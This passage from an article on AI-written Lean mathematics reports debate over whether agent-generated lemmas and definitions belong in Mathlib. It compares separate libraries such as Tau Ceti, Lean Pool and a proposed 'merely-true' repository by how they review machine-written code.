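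Ilin and Nugent partly agree with this side. They think a large collection of very specific lemmas can be useful in a repository that agents search, but they do not think it belongs in Mathlib, where people need a smaller, more carefully chosen set of theorems.

### The case for good definitions

In other replies to Buzzard, Chris Henson said he spent a lot of effort checking any definition that AI had helped to write, whereas Buzzard thought that checking the important ones would not take long. Anatole Dedecker doubted that AI could prove much without Mathlib's careful design to build on. Matthew Ballard argued that agents benefit from good code too, because very long proofs use up the limited amount of text a model can consider at once and slow Lean down.

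The Grothendieck project supports Ballard's point. The agent's proofs were much cleaner when they used only objects from Mathlib. Those that depended on its own definitions were extremely bad at first and improved after it wrote interfaces for them. This evidence concerns only code quality, since Ilin and Nugent did not measure whether the better interfaces also reduced the work needed for new proofs.

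Despite its size, the Fermat run is also a limited guide to later work. The agents started from foundations that people had designed in Mathlib. Narrow definitions were enough for their theorem but would not be enough for the Langlands program, where the statements themselves contain difficult concepts. If a definition is too narrow, the next project also has to do the conversion.

Some objections would apply even if the code worked well. Chris Birkbeck worried that people would stop contributing to Mathlib once an ugly version of a result existed, because they would get little credit for cleaning it up. Bryan Wang thought companies might keep private copies instead of cooperating, and that a library that grew unchecked might no longer run on a mathematician's own computer.

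### Separate libraries for machine-written code

Several projects now try to keep machine-written mathematics available without asking Mathlib's maintainers to review it. They differ mainly in how much they check beyond the proof:

| Library | Who reviews the code | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | General, well-designed and maintainable |
| Tau Ceti | AI, using rules that people write | Correct and reusable |
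| Lean Pool | Linters and AI | Complete proofs that work with the latest Mathlib |
| Merely-true (proposed) | Nobody | Complete proofs that compile |

Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin drafted the merely-true proposal in late 2025 but had not launched it by February 2026. The proposed library would accept any complete proof from an identifiable contributor and delete every file that stopped compiling after a Lean update. Agents could then repair and restore the deleted files. thequantummilkman worried that large parts of the library would regularly vanish and preferred to replace broken proofs with `sorry`. Lean Pool's *lean-pool* describes a collection of separate projects that falls between merely-true and Mathlib.

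Tau Ceti, launched in July 2026, comes closest to testing Buzzard's idea with higher standards. People decide what the library should contain and write detailed plans, and AI agents write and maintain all the code. Other agents review it for duplication, generality, interface design and mistranslated statements. The project follows Mathlib's design decisions but does not submit code to it, although Mathlib's contributors can adapt whatever they find useful. Lean FRO's plan currently includes partial differential equations and the Jacobian of a curve.

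Tau Ceti depends on AI reviewers for the kind of judgement that Codex lacked in Xie and colleagues' test. Its developers give the reviewers detailed instructions to look for faults and are building a way to compare the quality of reviews. They accept that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first, and expect trust to grow as people and agents use them to prove more theorems.

Nobody seems to have measured how much poor definitions add to the cost of later work. Researchers could give the same agents the same new theorem twice, once with the original Grothendieck code and once with an expert's redesign of it, and compare the cost. They would also have to count the expert's hours.
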